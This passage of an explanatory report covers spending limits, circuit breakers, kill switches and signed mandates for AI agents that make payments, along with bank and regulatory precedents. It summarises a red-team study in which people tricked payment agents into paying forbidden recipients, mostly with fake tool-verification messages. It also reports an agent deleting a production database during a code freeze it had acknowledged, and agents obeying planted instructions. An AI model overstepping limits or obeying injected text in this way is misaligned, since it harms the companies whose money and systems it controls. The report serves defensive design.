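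A circuit breaker can slow an agent in stages before stopping it. *SPOQ* (2026), on teams of software-writing agents, recommends a warning at 80% of a model-usage budget, slower work at 90% and a halt at 100%. For payments, the gaps between these thresholds have to be large compared with each payment. Under a $20,000 limit, an agent that has sent three payments of $4,900 is at 74%, and the fourth takes it to 98%, crossing the warning and slowdown thresholds at once. Under a company-wide limit of $1 million, the same percentages leave time to react.

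A stop can also cover only the part that is failing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes starting with individual fast-moving agents or one part of a market, by limiting their request rate or making their transactions more expensive. Only the most serious cases would pause all non-essential activity. The labels that group payments for a limit work for stops too:

- If one agent keeps repeating payments, the software stops that agent.
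- If a supplier's bank details look forged, it blocks payments to that supplier from every agent.
- If an instant transfer has gone to the wrong place, it moves payments to a slower network, where the company can still cancel them.

Copies of the same model tend to share faults, so a company should stop more agents as a fault spreads. It could stop one agent the first time its breaker trips and the whole fleet if three agents trip theirs within an hour. The stopped agents could still read invoices and prepare drafts for a person to release.

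### Where the switch has to be

In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to make changes, but nothing between it and the database enforced the freeze, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out. An instruction to stop making payments can fail in the same way.

The kill switch should be in the payment software, which holds the bank credentials. In the design Nandi and colleagues propose, the agent can only submit requests to this software and has no access to its computer, keys, records or administrative controls. Once the software stops accepting requests, further requests from the agent therefore have no effect. A switch that only ends the agent's own program leaves any sub-agents running and every queued request in place.

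The switch also has to work when the company needs it. *Bounded Loops* suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. That question exposed a defect in the paper's own software, even though everything an operator could inspect had looked correct. Knight could have found its disconnected counter in 2005 with such a test. A breaker should also open if its measurements stop arriving, because otherwise a crashed monitor looks the same as low activity.

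Someone must also be able to reach the switch. In another scenario from *The Law of Stop*, an agent lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. A night clerk who notices duplicate payments but has no permission to stop them is in a similar position. Stopping a faulty agent a few minutes too early usually does little harm, so a company can let many employees stop an agent but only a few restart it.

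### Who may restart the agent

The agent should never be able to reset its own breaker, and neither should any agent that depends on its work. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that a halted system resume full operation only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. For payments, the person who restarts the agent should know what caused the stop, what has changed since, and which payments went out.

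That person should probably not be the one whose invoices are late. The European Commission's trading regulation covers a related case, in which a firm wants to submit an order that its own controls have blocked. Risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated individual must authorize it. The exception applies to one trade, temporarily and only in exceptional circumstances.

Restarting an agent should not reset its daily total. If it had sent $14,700 of its $20,000 daily limit before the breaker tripped, it has $5,300 left afterwards. After a two-hour stop, sixty invoices may also be waiting, and paying them all within five minutes could trip the spending breaker again. The software can release them in small groups, checking each invoice against the payments that were still being processed when the agent stopped.

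### Attackers who trip the breaker

An attacker who cannot steal from a company may still be able to stop it from paying its suppliers by triggering a circuit breaker. Suppose a breaker halts all supplier payments when more than 20% of an hour's requests fail. In a normal hour the agents make 40 requests and two fail. An attacker who controls one supplier's email account sends 12 invoices that name a closed bank account. Now 14 of 52 requests fail, or 27%, and the breaker halts payments to every supplier.

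Counting each payee once would prevent a single supplier from tripping the breaker with repeated failures. The attacker's 12 failures would count as one, so three of 41 payees (7%) would have a failure and the breaker would stay closed. The software can separately block the supplier whose payments keep failing. An attacker with many supplier accounts could still trip the breaker, but new suppliers normally need approval before anyone pays them.

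Automatic resets help the attacker, who can send another bad invoice each time the breaker goes half-open. A person restarting the agents can block the source first. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed cost cap is also open to attack, because a hostile tool can make each step more expensive and use up the budget before the agent finishes its task.

Limits have the same weakness. Mohammadi warns that an attacker who cannot steal the money in a shared budget can instead tie it up in reservations, leaving no room for genuine payments. Reservation deadlines and workflow budgets also help with this. For wages, taxes and other payments that cannot wait, a company also needs a way for people to pay by hand while the agents are stopped, and to record those payments in the same ledger.

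## How high to set a limit, and what a limit costs

A low limit blocks payments that a company wants to make, and a high one lets a faulty agent send more money before anything stops it. A company can roughly estimate both costs and choose the limit with the lowest total.

### Blocked days and possible losses

Suppose an agent's daily payments follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of $12,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000, so about two days in three fall between $8,000 and $16,000. A $20,000 limit is two standard deviations above the average, and the agent's invoices would exceed it on about 2.3% of days, or about six of the 250 working days in a year.

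Suppose each blocked day costs the company $200 in staff time and late fees. Suppose also that about once a year a fault or an attacker makes the agent spend its whole daily limit, and the company loses three quarters of that money.

| Daily limit | Blocked days a year | Cost of blocked days | Expected loss from faults | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | 40 | $7,900 | $12,000 | $19,900 |
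| $20,000 | 6 | $1,100 | $15,000 | $16,100 |
| $24,000 | 0.3 | $70 | $18,000 | $18,100 |

The $20,000 limit is the cheapest of the three. If such faults happened once in ten years, the $24,000 limit would be cheapest, at about $1,900 a year compared with $2,600 for the $20,000 limit.

The best limit is the one at which an extra dollar would save as much in blocked days as it added in expected losses. That is the limit *L*, above the average, where

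*k* × *f*(*L*) = *p* × *u*.

Here *k* is the cost of a blocked day, *f*(*L*) is the height of the bell curve at *L*, *p* is the chance of a fault on any one day, and *u* is the share of the money lost. The formula gives a limit of about $19,800 for one fault a year and $23,600 for one every ten years. Few companies know how often their agents will fail, but a tenfold error in estimating the fault rate moves the limit by only $3,800.

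Real payments bunch together more than a bell curve allows. If the average rises to $24,000 on the last working day of each month, a $20,000 limit blocks payments on about ten of those twelve days. The company could set a higher limit for those dates and keep the $20,000 limit for the rest of the year. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, varies its limits by time of day. Under Banco Central do Brasil's *Instrução Normativa BCB Nº 331* (2022), the default limit on payments from one individual to another was 1,000 reais (about $200) between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. A company whose agent seldom pays anyone at night could also set a lower limit at night without blocking many legitimate payments.

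A company can also set a limit without assuming a bell curve, by sorting last year's daily totals. A limit equal to the seventh-largest total would have blocked payments on six days. The totals should be based on what the agent asked to pay, because the old limit reduced what it actually paid on the largest days. They should also leave out duplicates and fraud, or the new limit will be high enough to allow them.

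### Twenty agents under one limit

Twenty such agents, each with its own $20,000 limit, can together send $400,000 a day, but they average $240,000. A single limit for the fleet can be lower if the agents' busy days fall at different times. If the agents' demand is independent, the standard deviation of the total is $4,000 × √20, or about $17,900, and a limit two standard deviations above the average is about $276,000. That limit blocks the fleet on 2.3% of days, the same rate at which the individual limits block each agent, and reduces the most the fleet can send in a day by $124,000.

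If all the agents are busy on the same days, the standard deviation of the total is 20 × $4,000 = $80,000. The limit has to be $400,000, which is no tighter than the separate limits. Between these extremes, with *n* agents whose daily totals have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation is

$4,000 × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)).

| Correlation between agents | Fleet limit two standard deviations above average | Days blocked by a $276,000 limit |
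|---|---|---|
| 0 | $276,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | $301,000 | 12% |
| 0.3 | $333,000 | 22% |
| 0.5 | $356,000 | 27% |
| 1 | $400,000 | 33% |

With a correlation of even 0.1, the $276,000 limit blocks transactions on five times as many days as the company planned for. The company may not discover this during a quiet quarter, because agents that act independently on ordinary days can still react together to a price change or a supplier's deadline. The lower limit still caps the damage from a shared fault at $276,000 instead of $400,000, but it delays legitimate work on the busiest days.

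### How alike agents are

Mohammadi compared recorded runs in which agents met the same planted instruction while working on different tasks, and found 84% average agreement across 35 groups of at least 20 runs. This suggests that agents are far from independent.

The other half of the study looked at 165 customer-service tasks that agents attempted at least three times. It compared how often runs of the same task took the same outside action with how often they would if actions were assigned to tasks at random. For some actions, agreement was up to 198 standard deviations above chance. Outside actions made up only 22% of tool calls, and each agent typically took only a few, near the end of its run. A burst of payments is therefore more likely to come from many agents at once than from one busy agent.

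The customer-service result is weaker evidence because any competent agent should refund a customer who is owed one, and human clerks would agree with one another as well. The planted instructions are better evidence, since the agents had different jobs and none of them should have obeyed. Neither result measures the correlation of daily spending, so a company can't look up 84% in the table above. It can calculate a correlation from its own agents' daily totals and assume a higher one for a bad day.

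Agents can also become alike by copying one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message, and the probability that it picked an option was close to that option's share of what it could see, especially on the page it was reading. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and each lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. These choices involved no money, so agents may copy less when they are spending it. Still, a purchasing agent that can read other agents' recent orders could copy them in a similar way, and a company could avoid this risk by showing each agent only its own orders.

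Correlation also undermines limits on averages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes software that estimates the probability that an action will break a policy before the agent takes it. The software calibrates its rules to keep the expected number of violations across the fleet within a budget. That expected number is the same whether agents fail separately or together. If each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of making a wrong payment today, the expected number of wrong payments is one. Independent agents would make five or more on about one day in 390, while agents that always failed together would make all 20 on one day in 20. A company that cannot afford 20 wrong payments has to set its limit for a day when all its agents fail together.

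### Budget size in the purchasing simulation

Mohammadi also varied the size of the simulated purchasing company's shared budget. A budget equal to the $250,000 tolerance let through every routine purchase proposed before the price alert but only 14% of the burst that followed. Half that budget still let through 93% of the routine purchases. A tight budget mostly restricts the company's response to the alert, which protects the company if the alert is forged but is a real loss if it is genuine.

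Larger budgets let through more of the burst, but the risk of exceeding the tolerance grew once the budget passed 1.5 times the tolerance. When the budget was double the tolerance, up to 33% of runs exceeded the tolerance. A $375,000 budget allows about $721,000 of purchases, which normally lose about $180,000. Using that spare room is risky because the same purchases would lose about $541,000 in a burst that cut recovery to 25%.

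The burst also harms later work, because once the agents have used up the budget, the software refuses routine purchases until the next window. Agent caps, workflow sub-budgets and extra approvals all reduce this problem, but each has drawbacks.

- **Fair shares.** The 5% cap that held back colluding agents restricts honest ones too. Their share is $12,500 in charges, enough for one purchase of about $24,000. An agent with authority to place a $50,000 order could not place it, and one that had bought $15,000 of stock could not do so again in the same window. An equal split among all 50 agents would be worse. Each could buy only about $9,600, less than the typical order, even if the other 49 were idle.
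- **Sub-budgets.** A 60% cap on each workflow lets the agents within it share. It gets in the way only when one workflow has a genuine need for more than 60% of the budget.
- **Paced re-authorization.** Letting an approver release extra actions restored most of the work after the burst, but the added exposure came to 30% of the company's tolerance. Mohammadi wants a cap on the rate of such approvals, so that an attacker who has used up the budget can't simply ask people for more.

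The simulation probably overstates the lost work, because it leaves out refunds that would free up room under the limit. Mohammadi acknowledges that it also overstates safety, because the charges were constructed to fit the simulated losses. A company would have to estimate its own charges.

### How banks limit the companies that send payments

Banks set cumulative limits long before AI agents existed. The Automated Clearing House (ACH) is the US network for batches of ordinary payments, such as wages and bills. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, requires a bank to set, enforce and review an exposure limit for each company that sends payments through the bank.

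The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, treats setting these limits as a lending decision. When a company sends wages by ACH, its bank commits to the payments before the company has to supply the money. According to the OCC's *Automated Clearing House Activities* (2006), the bank should study the company's finances, decide how much unsecured credit it would give, and set limits for both daily and multi-day settlement. If a company sends a $40,000 file on Monday and another on Tuesday, and neither has settled by Tuesday night, the bank is exposed to $80,000 even though each file fits a $50,000 daily limit.

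A limit should also reflect what the company normally sends. *ODFI Risk Management*, from the payments association EPCOR, says that a customer whose payments never exceed $5,000 a month should not have a $50,000 monthly limit. It also recommends considering wires and other products alongside ACH when setting the limit. Judged against normal volume, a $20,000 daily limit is reasonable for an agent that averages $12,000 a day, but giving every agent a $500,000 limit is not.

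A limit is still useful when the customer has to put the money in the account first. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says that such prefunding does not control fraud or the risk of returned payments. Bennett (2025), in *Why are Exposure Limits So Important?*, gives the example of a fraudster who takes over a company's account and sends unusually large payments. Prefunding doesn't stop them because the money is already in the account, but a limit gives the bank a reason to call the company before letting them go. Bennett's other example is a payroll firm that pays everyone twice, which a limit can catch if the bank adds up payments over several settlement dates.

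Like that fraudster, a faulty AI agent spends money the company really has. The bank's limit may not stop it. If the bank is willing to extend a large company $500,000 of credit a day, a faulty agent could send far more than usual without reaching that figure. The company needs its own, lower limit for the agent.

### Limits based on what a bank can afford to lose

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bases its limit on a bank's capital instead of the bank's usual payments. Banks pay one another through accounts at the Fed, and an account can go below zero during the day, which the Fed calls a daylight overdraft. If the bank failed before repaying, the Fed would bear the loss. The Fed caps uncollateralized overdrafts at a multiple of the bank's capital, called the net debit cap. The table applies the multiples to a bank with $500 million of capital.

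| Category | Multiple of capital | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.25 | $1,125 million |
| Above average | 1.875 | $937.5 million |
| Average | 1.125 | $562.5 million |
| De minimis | 0.4 | $200 million |
| Exempt from filing | 0.2, up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Zero | 0 | $0 |

Banks must do more paperwork to get a higher cap. A bank in the exempt category files nothing, and one in the de minimis category needs a board resolution every year. For the top three categories, the bank must also assess its own creditworthiness, its management of funds during the day, its credit policies for customers, and its operating controls. A bank that gets the lowest possible rating on any one of the four cannot have a positive cap. A company could likewise require more evidence for a higher agent limit, such as a successful test of the kill switch.

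A limit based on capital can be very different from one based on demand. If a company can afford to lose $100,000 in a day, the 20 agents above should not have a limit of $276,000, however busy they are. The company would have to send some of their payments to people for approval, or use a reversible payment method.

Tight net debit caps can also disrupt healthy banks. The Fed published its first policy in 1985, and a review in 2000 found that a few healthy banks regularly ran into their caps, delayed payments and sometimes turned away business, according to the Federal Reserve (2012). From 2001 the Fed let some banks exceed their caps if they pledged collateral, which limited the added risk.

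Charging for exposure can reduce it too. Total daylight overdrafts fell by about 40% when the Fed introduced a fee on them in 1994. A company could charge each department for the exposure its agents create, although the charge would not restrain a faulty agent.

Net debit caps are less strict than a limit on an agent needs to be. The Federal Reserve (2023) checks overdrafts minute by minute, but after the fact. When it thinks a bank poses too much risk, it watches the account in real time and may reject or delay payments. For a simpler account it has been designing for payments firms, the Federal Reserve proposed no daylight credit, and access only to services that prevent overdrafts automatically. After-the-fact checks work for a bank because it can be held responsible for its overdraft the next day, but an agent that makes a payment every few seconds needs a limit that is enforced automatically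 before each payment.

### Raising a limit

It should be easy to lower an agent's limit but hard to raise it, because an attacker who can raise the limit doesn't need to evade it. A Reserve Bank can cut a bank's cap on its own initiative, but a bank that wants more collateralized capacity needs its board's approval, plus a written business case if the new total would exceed 2.25 times its capital. A company could let anyone who supervises an agent lower its limit, but let only the treasurer, who does not depend on the agent's invoices, raise it.

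Under the Brazilian central bank's 2022 rule for Pix, an individual's request to lower a limit took effect immediately. The customer's bank could refuse a request to raise one, and an approved increase took effect between 24 and 48 hours later. Registering a payee for a special limit took just as long, so it was not a way around the delay. The rules have changed since, but Central Bank of Brazil's *Instrução Normativa BCB 746* (2026), in force since October, still lets the customer's bank decide whether to grant an increase.

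Suppose an attacker takes over an agent's account and asks to raise a rolling $20,000 limit to $100,000. Without a delay, the attacker can take $100,000 that night. With a 24-hour delay, the attacker can take at most $20,000 before the increase takes effect, and the company has a day to cancel the request. The delay is useless if nobody hears about the request, so the software should notify someone through a channel the agent cannot read or change. A person who has to pay an urgent $30,000 invoice can approve that one payment without raising the limit.

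New EU payments rules let customers adjust the delay before a spending limit increase takes effect, or opt out of it. Contracts will have to explain how to do this, how to change a limit, and how long an increase takes, according to Chambers' *Could EU and UK payments law diverge*. An agent with its owner's login may be able to opt out too, so an opt-out should take effect only after the same delay.

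A new agent has no payment history to base a limit on. Brazil caps Pix payments from an unrecognized device at 200 reais each and 1,000 reais a day until the bank validates the device, according to The Paypers' *Brazil's central bank tightens Pix security on new devices*. A company could set equally low limits for a new agent and raise them after some weeks of correct payments. It should do the same when it replaces the model behind an existing agent, because the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

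Raising limits automatically is riskier. If software raises a limit by 10% after each day it blocks payments, an attacker who submits enough invoices to exceed the limit every day can push it from $20,000 to about $42,900 in eight days. An attacker can also push up a limit that is recalculated from last month's payments, but more slowly. Temporary increases, such as one for month-end, should expire automatically. EPCOR's *Establishing, Implementing, Reviewing ACH Exposure Limits* recommends documenting both temporary and permanent changes for the yearly review. The OCC's *Payment Systems* lists expired exposure limits among the items a bank's board may want reported.

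### Reviewers who approve by habit

When a payment exceeds a limit, most systems ask a person to approve it, and that person may start approving out of habit. According to Bennett, most banks and payroll firms report that customers "quickly approve" unusual items, such as bonuses, that go over an exposure limit. That may be because they recognize a genuine bonus at once, or because they hardly look. Bennett gives no figures on how many wrong payments they approve.

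False alarms encourage the habit, as duplicate alerts do, and a lower limit produces more false alarms. Suppose each of the 20 agents above sends one approval request on every day that its invoices exceed its limit, and that one request a year comes from a real fault.

| Limit for each agent | Requests a year | Share that are real faults |
|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | About 790 | 1 in 790 |
| $20,000 | About 110 | 1 in 110 |
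| $24,000 | About 7 | 1 in 7 |

A reviewer can investigate every request when there are seven a year, but will probably stop reading them when there are three every working day, so the $16,000 limit could let out more money than the $24,000 limit. A company can test whether its reviewers still read requests by occasionally sending them some they ought to reject, such as an invoice it has already paid, and counting how many they approve. If they approve most of them, it should raise the limit or have the software refuse such payments outright.

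## Payments within the limit that are still wrong, and who bears the loss

A well-chosen limit keeps losses affordable, but it applies equally to correct and wrong payments of the same size. An agent with a $5,000 approval threshold and a $20,000 daily limit can send $3,800 to a freight carrier or to a thief posing as the carrier. The limit controls only the amount, but whether the agent has authority to make a particular purchase also depends on whom it pays and what it buys.

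*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, separates "misuse under valid authorization" from weak intent binding, where little connects a payment to what the user asked for. Both can happen when payments stay within every limit.

### Three wrong payments

Suppose a company's agent makes these payments on a day when it has plenty of its limit left:

- A forged email gives a new bank account for the freight carrier, and the agent pays a genuine $3,800 invoice into it.
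- An employee asks for a flight from Austin to Chicago on the morning of September 14, for no more than $350. The agent books one for $310 on the evening of the 15th. The request comes from Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), and the mistake is hypothetical.
- A consultant the company often uses bills $4,000 for work that never took place, and the agent pays.

| Wrong payment | $20,000 daily limit | List of approved payee accounts | Restriction on what the agent may buy |
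|---|---|---|---|
| Freight invoice, forged account | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Flight on the wrong day | Allows | Allows | Blocks, if it includes the date |
| Consultant's false bill | Allows | Allows | Allows |

None of these controls catches the consultant's bill, because the payee, the amount and the type of work are all normal. Accountants catch such bills by comparing the invoice with the purchase order and a record that the goods or work were delivered. Software can make that comparison before the agent pays, but someone other than the agent has to record the delivery.

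A limit can also block a payment that the company wants. For example, the daily limit stops the agent from buying a $24,000 compressor even if the owner has authorized that exact purchase.

### Payee lists, purpose rules and single-use cards

An approved-payee list has to contain account numbers, because a thief can copy a supplier's name. A change of account should wait until a person has phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. The agent must not be able to add payees itself, or an attacker could have it add a fraudulent account and then pay it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer authorizes a euro transfer, and warn the customer if they differ. A company can program its payment software to stop the transfer on that warning, even if the agent tries to proceed.

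A list of approved payees does not determine which of them should get which payment. In the batch of payouts from *ActWithin*, an attacker could misdirect money using only approved recipients. Limits for each payee help, but the payments company Dakota warns customers that confusing them with a limit on the total is the most common way to authorize more than they intended. Three payees that share a cap of $10,000 a month can receive $10,000 between them, but they can receive $30,000 if each has its own $10,000 cap.

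Purpose rules restrict what the agent can buy, for example by merchant category, product number or purchase order. They work best on facts that software can compare. A rule that allows travel bookings would let through a flight on the wrong date unless it also checked the date.

A single-use card number works for one purchase, usually up to a set amount. A merchant or thief who keeps the number cannot charge it again, so one mistake can lose at most the amount on that card. But an agent that can create cards freely could issue itself ten $500 cards and spend $5,000, so the software should reserve each card's full amount against the daily limit when it issues the card.

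### Signed mandates

Merchants and card networks can't see a payee list kept in a company's own software. A signed mandate lets them check each purchase against the customer's conditions, which the customer signs and the agent presents with the purchase.

The best-documented version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for a purchase, a checkout mandate covering what the customer is buying and a payment mandate. Each can be open, with conditions that a future purchase must meet, or closed, covering one finished cart at a final price.

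Suppose a customer wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, and leaves the agent to buy them:

1. The customer signs the open mandates on a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates, which a hash ties to that exact cart.
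4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the payment against the customer's conditions and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions and completes the sale.

In this example, adapted from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a cart fails if it contains both red and blue shoes or has no socks. Ordinary code runs these checks, so an attacker cannot get past them by persuasion, as it might with a model. A merchant that doubts it can meet the request can also require the customer to return and confirm.

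Mandates have two weaknesses. The shopping agent drafts the conditions, so an agent under an attacker's influence could propose very broad ones, and a customer who signs by habit would approve them. Merchants also can't use code to verify some conditions, such as a request for shoes that are "not too flashy". Mastercard and Google's related standard, Verifiable Intent, treats amounts, products and payees as enforceable but descriptive fields only as information, according to the copy of its introduction at Ecosyste.ms.

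### AP2's budget terms

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget, which is a cumulative limit on all payments made under one mandate. Other terms restrict the size of each payment, the payees, the dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate.

Suppose a mandate allows up to 12 monthly payments of at most $100 each, with a total budget of $1,000. The agent can make ten $100 payments, and the budget blocks the eleventh. Without the $100 maximum, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 in the first month.

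The budget covers the life of the mandate and does not reset each day. A company that wants a daily limit of $20,000 would have to sign a new mandate every day or define its own condition, which AP2 permits. The budget also applies to only one mandate, so a customer who signs a second one gives the agent a second budget.

Two details in the specification could cause errors:

- **Units.** AP2 expresses a payment amount in cents, so 27999 means $279.99, and it defines the maximum for each payment in cents too. But one of its examples gives that maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars, and the example budget is 1000.00. Software that read a maximum of 20000 cents as dollars would allow a $20,000 payment instead of a $200 one.
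- **Counting.** A payment passes if the maximum number of uses is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". If a program counts only earlier payments, a mandate for 12 payments allows a thirteenth.

The credential provider also has to keep a running total of spending against a signed budget, because a merchant sees only its own sales. If a mandate covers two cards from different providers, they need to share one total, or each might let the agent spend the full budget. Software that supports mandates does not always enforce the budget. Farigate, which sells a gate that checks agents' payments, says in its documentation that its product records a mandate's budget and reuse terms but does not yet enforce them. A company that relied on that gate would have evidence of overspending afterwards, but the gate would not have stopped it.

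To prevent double spending through simultaneous payments, AP2 forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives notice that the last attempt was rejected. But the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the credential provider should reserve the amount itself and refuse a second request that would exceed the remaining budget. Version 0.2 leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it offers no standard way to divide a budget among sub-agents.

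### The card networks' versions

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record, so the parties to a dispute can check what the customer authorized (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). Verifiable Intent's conditions resemble AP2's, with allowed merchants and products for the purchase and allowed payees for the payment, according to an Internet-Draft posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. Anyone can post such a draft, and it is not an official standard.

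Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, and the announcement describes what the record should achieve but describes no test of it. Elsewhere, Mastercard calls "translating delegated intent into enforceable constraint" the decisive challenge and reports that only one person in ten is willing to let an agent complete a purchase alone.

Visa replaces the card number with a token bound to one agent and promises controls that keep the agent's payments in line with the user's authenticated instructions. Agents must sign their requests, and Visa uses a registry to validate the signatures. Before an agent can obtain payment credentials, the customer normally has to set up a passkey, a sign-in method tied to a device. If that fails, Visa tells developers to send the customer through another identity check rather than retry silently. Merchants can also use the service to record a customer's consent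 and set a spending limit, according to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce*.

### 4,371 attacks on a simulated bank

All these designs place the check outside the language model. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much difference that makes. In 2026 Uchibeke's company offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could trick an AI payment agent at a simulated bank into paying someone it shouldn't. Participants made 4,371 attempts, which Uchibeke then replayed against 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

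In one version, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, software first checked each transfer against a written policy and refused any that broke it. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools. The main comparison covers three policies, each of which limited the amount and allowed payments only to one or three named recipients.

| | Model alone | With the external check |
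|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The models requested payments about equally often with and without the check, so it did not work by discouraging them. The check examined 25,640 transfers and refused 187, including 148 for a forbidden recipient, 17 for an invalid amount and 13 for breaking a limit. Among runs that Uchibeke matched by model, attack and format, 105 paid a forbidden recipient without the check and none did with it.

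The 140 failures came from only 24 of 790 attack sessions, and a single session produced 67. In 112 of the failures, the attacker had typed a fake message that looked like the output of the bank's recipient-verification tool. This worked at least once on each of seven models. The external check looked up the actual recipient and did not use the conversation, so the fake messages had no effect on it. Because so few people found a successful attack, the rate of about one failure in 550 runs is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

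Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, but relying on one of them instead of the external check would be a weak defense. Most of the successful attacks fooled only one or two models, so a model's clean record may only mean that nobody had yet written the attack that would fool it. The external check's record of zero failures is stronger evidence because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is. Allowing for the small number of independent sessions, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the check's failure rate at 0.38% of sessions.

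Uchibeke designed, ran and analyzed the test, and also founded APort Technologies, which develops the check. To offset this conflict of interest, Uchibeke released the results and the scoring code, and used a main measure that counts completed transfers without any judgment by a person or model. Relying on a model's judgment could have missed failures, since one of two other models that reviewed the transcripts missed 36% of the confirmed ones.

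Uchibeke's test measured whether the agent paid an allowed recipient, so it provides little evidence about cumulative limits. Two of the policies included a daily cap, but Uchibeke did not count whether the agent stayed within it. A payee rule is also much easier to enforce than a daily cap because it needs no record of earlier payments. Even with a check outside the model, a daily cap can fail when many payments arrive at once, as in Peng's experiment.

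The test also did not measure whether the allowed payments were right. Under the strictest of the three policies, the models asked to pay in 79% of runs, nearly always to the one approved recipient. The instructions let them pay that recipient if the request had the right documents, so these payments were not necessarily mistakes. But the people who wrote the requests were trying to trick the bank, and the check would have allowed payment of a false bill from the approved recipient just as it would a true one. The test included no ordinary customers, so it does not show how often the check would block legitimate payments.

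### What banks and shops allow in late 2026

The four large US institutions that bar outside agents from moving money still let authorized connections read balances. Customers keep trying to do more than that, and Charles Schwab blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. JPMorganChase is building its own feature for moving idle cash, and Bank of America is writing liability rules with the companies that develop agents.

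Banks are less consistent about cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that JPMorganChase blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, but that agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, but agents already spend on its cards. The difference makes some sense, because card payments are easier to reverse.

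Stripe gives agents one-time virtual cards so that their purchases go through. Merchants complain that the card networks class these as commercial cards, which cost more to accept. Other firms already let customers cap an agent's spending, such as Meow and Circle with the daily limits described earlier.

Shops have started to assign responsibility for AI agents' purchases in their terms of service. Since March 22, Target's terms have treated purchases by a customer's AI agent as "transactions authorized by you", according to Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility*. Target also does not guarantee that outside AI tools will act as the customer intends. A customer who sets a $1,000 limit and whose agent buys the wrong television for $600 would have trouble calling the purchase unauthorized.

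### Official limits on payments without a person

In 2026, Singapore's central bank proposed runtime safeguards specifically for AI agents, but the proposal is not binding. Many of the binding limits that affect agents come from older rules on payments that a customer sets up once and does not approve individually.

In India, for example, a customer authenticates when registering a recurring payment, and later charges of up to 15,000 rupees (under $200) need no further authentication. The Reserve Bank of India set this limit in 2022 and a higher one of 100,000 rupees for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills in 2023. The customer must get notice at least 24 hours before each charge, which leaves time to cancel. The limits apply to each charge, so a customer with ten recurring payments under the 15,000-rupee limit could lose up to 150,000 rupees in a day without authenticating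 again.

India's caps, the UK's open banking limits and the EU's counters for small payments all apply whether a person or an AI agent starts the payment.

### Who pays when a US consumer's agent goes wrong

Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank login and tells it to spend no more than $200 a day, and the agent sends a seller $900. Under Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, the bank must bear most of the loss from an unauthorized transfer. But a transfer does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, this holds even when a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer is fully liable until telling the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. By that reasoning, the bank bears none of the $900 loss, despite the $200 instruction.

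A customer whose login is stolen loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of learning of it, and usually at most $500 if they report it later. The loss can be larger if they ignore a bank statement for over 60 days.

Regulation E refers to a "person", and software is not one. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person to whom the customer gave access, or the agent as the customer's tool, like a web browser. Either way, the customer would probably bear the loss. The customer has a better argument if an attacker took control of the agent, because under the commentary a transfer is unauthorized when someone obtained access by fraud. The bank could reply that the attacker never had the login and only got the agent to use it.

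A limit set with the bank is more useful than an instruction to the agent. If the bank has agreed to block transfers above $200 a day and lets $900 through, the customer can argue that the bank made an error on the extra $700. The first $200 would still be the customer's loss.

Credit cards give more protection. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, and the cardholder can dispute goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. Neither right clearly helps with the wrong flight, because the airline sold what the agent ordered. A signed mandate might help, since it would show that the customer asked for September 14. Under AP2 the merchant must check the cart against the customer's conditions, so an airline that ignored the date would have a weaker case. AP2 does not cover how to use that evidence to decide a dispute.

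### Consumers elsewhere

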